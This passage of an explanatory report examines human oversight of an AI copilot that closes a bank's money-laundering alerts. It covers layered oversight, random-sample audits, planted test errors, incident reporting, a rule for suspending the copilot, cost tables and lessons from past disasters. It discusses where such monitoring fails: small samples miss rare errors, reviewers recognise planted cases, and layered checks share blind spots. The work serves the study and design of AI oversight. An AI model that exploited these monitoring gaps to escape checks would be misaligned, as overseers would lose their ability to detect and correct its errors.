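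According to the handbook, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. The method's developers make this claim, and the handbook doesn't set out the comparisons behind it. Leveson (2003) applied STPA to a public water system, including its organisational and social parts, so the method isn't limited to machines. STPA can reveal that a bank lacks feedback about misses, but it can't estimate how many there are.

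### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI. They divide oversight into at least three layers, and in each one people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with a single output before it causes harm. A reviewer escalates the bakery's alert.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the tool, the task or the organisation. An analyst notices that several misses involved branch notes and has the copilot connected to them.
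- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. An officer finds that the bank has never tested its reviewers and orders a test.

The layers describe roles rather than departments, so one person can work in more than one layer. A bank's alert desk, for example, belongs to the compliance function, but most of its work is real-time oversight.

To monitor successfully, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the ability to act and an action that is practical in the circumstances. In the bakery case, the information is missing. A reviewer who learns of such a gap can flag it to the systemic layer, provided someone there is responsible for responding.

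Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The researchers don't report whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

### Sampling the closures that nobody reads

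If reviewers read only the riskiest tenth of the copilot's closures, 8,397 go unread each month. In the running example, 6 of these are misses. Monitoring the unread closures with a random sample rarely finds a miss.

A 2% monthly sample contains about 168 closures and, on average, 0.12 misses. Auditors would find about one miss every eight months and would have a 23% chance of finding none in a year. At an hour per case, the sample takes 168 hours a month. To find one miss a month on average, they would have to investigate about 1,400 closures, which would take longer than having reviewers read all 9,330.

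A clean result is also weak evidence. Auditors would investigate about 2,000 closures in a year. If they found no misses, the bank could be 95% confident only that the unread closures contained no more than about 12 misses a month, which is twice the true number.

The sample is better at detecting a sudden rise in misses. If an update cut the copilot off from a database and the unread misses rose from 6 to 100 a month, the sample would contain two of them on average, with an 87% chance of at least one in the first month. All these figures assume that auditors recognise every miss in the sample. To do so, they have to search the bank's records from scratch, because the copilot's summary may omit the same evidence again.

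### Planting known errors

Planting errors is an easier way for the bank to measure how well its reviewers catch them. Suppose it plants 30 among the month's 933 cases and the reviewers catch 18. The estimated hit rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%. At those rates, reviewers would catch between about 6 and 11 of the 14 real misses in the queue.

One month's result is therefore too imprecise for judging small changes. If reviewers caught only 12 of the 30 errors the following month, the fall from 60% to 40% could be due to chance. Pooling four months would give a narrower interval, about 51% to 68% if reviewers caught 72 of 120 errors.

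Planting more cases can't correct a result that is misleading for other reasons. The most serious reason is that planted errors, like practice cases, tend to involve familiar kinds of laundering and may be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors that contain a visible contradiction and 20% of errors that can be found only by searching branch records. If every planted error is of the first kind but real errors are split evenly between the two, the test will show a hit rate of 60% when the true rate is 40%.

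Reviewers can also recognise planted cases. A reviewer who looks up an invented bakery in the branch system will find no such customer, so the most thorough reviewers are the most likely to recognise the test. To prevent this, the bank would have to create matching records in every system reviewers might search, or adapt old cases they haven't seen.

Planting 30 errors also raises the share of wrong cases from one in 67 to about one in 22, and people tend to catch a larger share of what they are looking for when it is more common. The measured hit rate may therefore be higher than it would be without planted errors. This matters less if the bank plants errors every month, because reviewers then work under the conditions it measured.

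Reviewers can raise their hit rate by escalating more cases, so the bank should report wrong reversals alongside that rate, especially if either figure affects anyone's pay. Someone outside the desk must also withdraw planted cases after escalation, so that no investigator reports an invented customer to the authorities.

### Reporting incidents

The bank can measure how often reviewers fail by planting errors, and reports of real errors can help explain why they fail. When a reviewer catches something the copilot missed, a useful report of that near miss would record what the copilot overlooked, where the reviewer found it and which version of the copilot was running. If an update later proves faulty, the bank can use the version records to trace the closures it affected.

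Managers also have to act on bad news. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed a danger from rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run led to its collapse.

Incentives can suppress reports before they reach a manager. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, said that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added that people stay silent because hierarchies are oppressive or because they fear seeming incompetent or negative. Protected reporting schemes in aviation and medicine make it safer for staff to disclose a hazard.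 An alert desk could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest error they report themselves.

Even honest reporting covers only the errors that people notice. David Bates of Harvard told the workshop that medicine often depends on spontaneous reports and that this reduces harm less than hoped. At the bank, a fall in reports could mean that the copilot had improved, or that reviewers had become less attentive or more afraid to report errors. If reviewers still caught as many planted errors as before, inattention would be a less likely explanation.

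### Authority to suspend the copilot

When monitoring reveals a serious problem, someone has to be able to stop using the tool. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool for the affected medical conditions, informs the digital team and reports the problem to the vendor. The hospital can keep using the tool for other conditions.

Formal authority may fail under pressure. Engineers warned that launching the Challenger space shuttle in cold weather was dangerous, and their managers launched it anyway. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation has to agree in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive. They point to large technology companies, which use an "error budget" to limit how often a service may fail. Once failures exceed the limit, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but must explain the decision in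 a formal review.

The bank could similarly agree to suspend the copilot for the affected type of alert whenever the monthly sample contains two or more misses. With 6 misses among the unread closures, this rule would trigger a suspension by chance about once in 15 years. If the number of misses jumped to 100, the rule would have a 60% chance of stopping the copilot in the first month and an 84% chance within two months. A rule based on one miss would react faster, but would cause a suspension about every nine months even if the number of misses stayed at 6.

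The bank also needs people to do the work while the copilot is off. Handling every alert by hand takes about 14 analysts. A desk that had shrunk to four reviewers couldn't manage that, so an executive might hesitate to suspend the whole copilot. Suspending it for 500 foreign transfers to small businesses would add only about 100 hours of work, at 12 minutes per transfer. The bank would also have to reopen alerts of that type that it had already closed, and decide what test the copilot must pass before it is turned back on.

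### The cost of oversight

Under these assumptions, overseeing the copilot's closures takes 537 hours a month:

| Activity | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Reading the riskiest tenth, at 20 minutes each | 311 |
| Investigating 9 wrong reversals | 18 |
| Investigating the 2% sample | 168 |
| Preparing 30 planted errors, at an hour each | 30 |
| Reading the planted errors | 10 |
| **Total** | **537** |

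Reading every closure and investigating the wrong reversals took 1,119 hours and produced no estimate of the hit rate. The new arrangement takes less than half as long, even though measurement takes up 39% of its hours. A bank under pressure to save money might be tempted to cut the sample, because nobody would notice the difference for months.

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70–75% of those costs and tokens for 20–25%. Pan concludes that approving too many actions by hand can cancel the savings from automation. MongoDB sells software to firms that automate, but the concern is reasonable.

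Oversight's share of total cost is a poor guide to whether there is too much oversight. If oversight costs $72 of every $100 and tokens cost $22, halving the price of tokens raises oversight's share to 81% without anyone doing more checking. Comparing the cost of each check with the harm it prevents is more useful. Pan suggests collecting evidence on where people catch serious problems and where they only add delay. He also accepts that a rarely used checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability.

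### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating mistakes that safety researchers have studied for decades. The "AUC" in their title stands for "area under the curve", a measure of how well a model separates two kinds of case. A high score describes one component, whereas safety depends on how people, software and organisations interact. They draw six "unlearned lessons", which the last column applies to a bank:

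| Lesson | Earlier failure | Possible equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Treating the copilot's test score as proof that the desk is safe |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Paying managers to shrink the backlog |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Launching the copilot before measuring unaided reviewers |
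| Organisations suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Leaving poor hit rates out of reports to the board |
| Safe components don't guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl | Testing search and summary separately, but never together |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | Uber's crash in Tempe | Telling reviewers to verify everything |

Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. A vendor makes a similar argument when it offers one bank's results as evidence for using its AI copilot at another bank with different customers and records.

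The main weakness of these lessons is that they come from organisations that failed. Many firms rush work and reward growth without having a disaster, and Kroll and colleagues don't compare them with the firms that failed. Rasmussen's ferry case has the same limitation. A bank can use such cases to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how much a particular bonus or deadline raises the risk.

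Kroll and colleagues are cautious about remedies too. They don't think an organisation can install a safety culture like a piece of software, and they think the value of documentation still needs testing. They recommend giving critics a formal role, but cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as an exercise. A bank would therefore gain little from appointing a critic of the copilot without giving that person access to the test results and the power to delay a release.

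### Sociotechnical alignment in the risk formula

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, want to include the fit between people, technology and organisation in the calculation of risk. They start from a standard definition of risk as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences:

R = {⟨scenario, likelihood, consequence⟩}

They then add a factor called sociotechnical alignment, or STA:

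R = STA × {⟨scenario, likelihood, consequence⟩}

STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 means good alignment reduces the risk, 1 means no effect, and a value above 1 means poor alignment increases it. STA depends on technical, human and organisational alignment. Possible indicators include the AI system's transparency, its operators' competence and the strength of the organisation's safety culture.

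Flehmig and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI tool predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Another version of the design adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. The researchers point out that these additions could increase risk as well as reduce it, for example if operators don't understand the monitor or it contradicts their judgement. A conventional assessment would probably conclude that the additions reduce risk.

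That is a sensible warning, but nobody can yet calculate STA. The researchers give no formula for combining its three parts, and acknowledge that they haven't tested the indicators, decided how to weight them or formally validated the approach. The hydrogen example gives no STA values. The multiplication sign stands only for "interaction", because the standard definition is a list, not a number.

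Putting numbers into the formula would create further problems. If the factor multiplied likelihoods, a scenario with a 60% chance and an STA of 2 would have a 120% chance. The upper limit also seems arbitrary, because reviewers who catch none of the 14 misses they see let through 2.5 times as many as reviewers who catch 60% of them (14 compared with 5.6). A measured hit rate also already reflects reviewers' training, time and trust in the copilot, so multiplying the result by STA would count them twice.

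A bank could measure something close to STA by comparing two review arrangements. Suppose its reviewers let 5.6 of the 14 misses through when they have 20 minutes and full records, and 8.4 through when they have six minutes and only a summary. They let through two-thirds as many misses under the first arrangement as under the second. This ratio applies only to those tasks and reviewers, but the bank can check it with planted errors, which it can't do with a score for safety culture.

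### Whether more layers of oversight help

More layers of checking can make oversight worse because each person who checks a case may rely on the others, as Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example. Rasmussen argues that skipping one check has no visible effect when the other defences hold, as they usually do, so pressure to save money gradually weakens all of them. Kroll and colleagues recommend overlapping checks but warn that these create new coordination problems.

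Layers of review can also miss the same errors. Suppose three people check each of the copilot's 20 misses in turn, and each catches half of those that reach them. If their errors are independent, between 2 and 3 misses get through. But if 10 of the misses can be caught only with a record that is absent from the file all three read, those 10 get through, along with about one other. A fourth reader of the same file would hardly change the total.

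This objection is strong against layers that repeat the same check, but weaker against the framework of Gaube and colleagues, which gives each layer a different task. The reviewer decides one case, while the systemic overseer looks for causes across many cases and changes the tool. A layer that repeats a check is still useful if it draws on different evidence. If the third person searched the bank's records from scratch and caught half of the 10 hidden misses, the total number of misses that got through would fall from about 11 to 6.

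Naming one manager for each decision, including suspension, would keep responsibility from being spread among several people. The bank can also plant errors at different points to test each layer separately, and remove any check that catches nothing the others miss.

Some causes affect every layer at once. A bank that needs to cut costs may shorten reviews, shrink the audit sample and postpone a fix to the copilot in the same quarter. The regulator may not notice if it relies on the bank's own figures. It could get independent evidence by supplying its own test cases, and compare banks by giving each the same cases.
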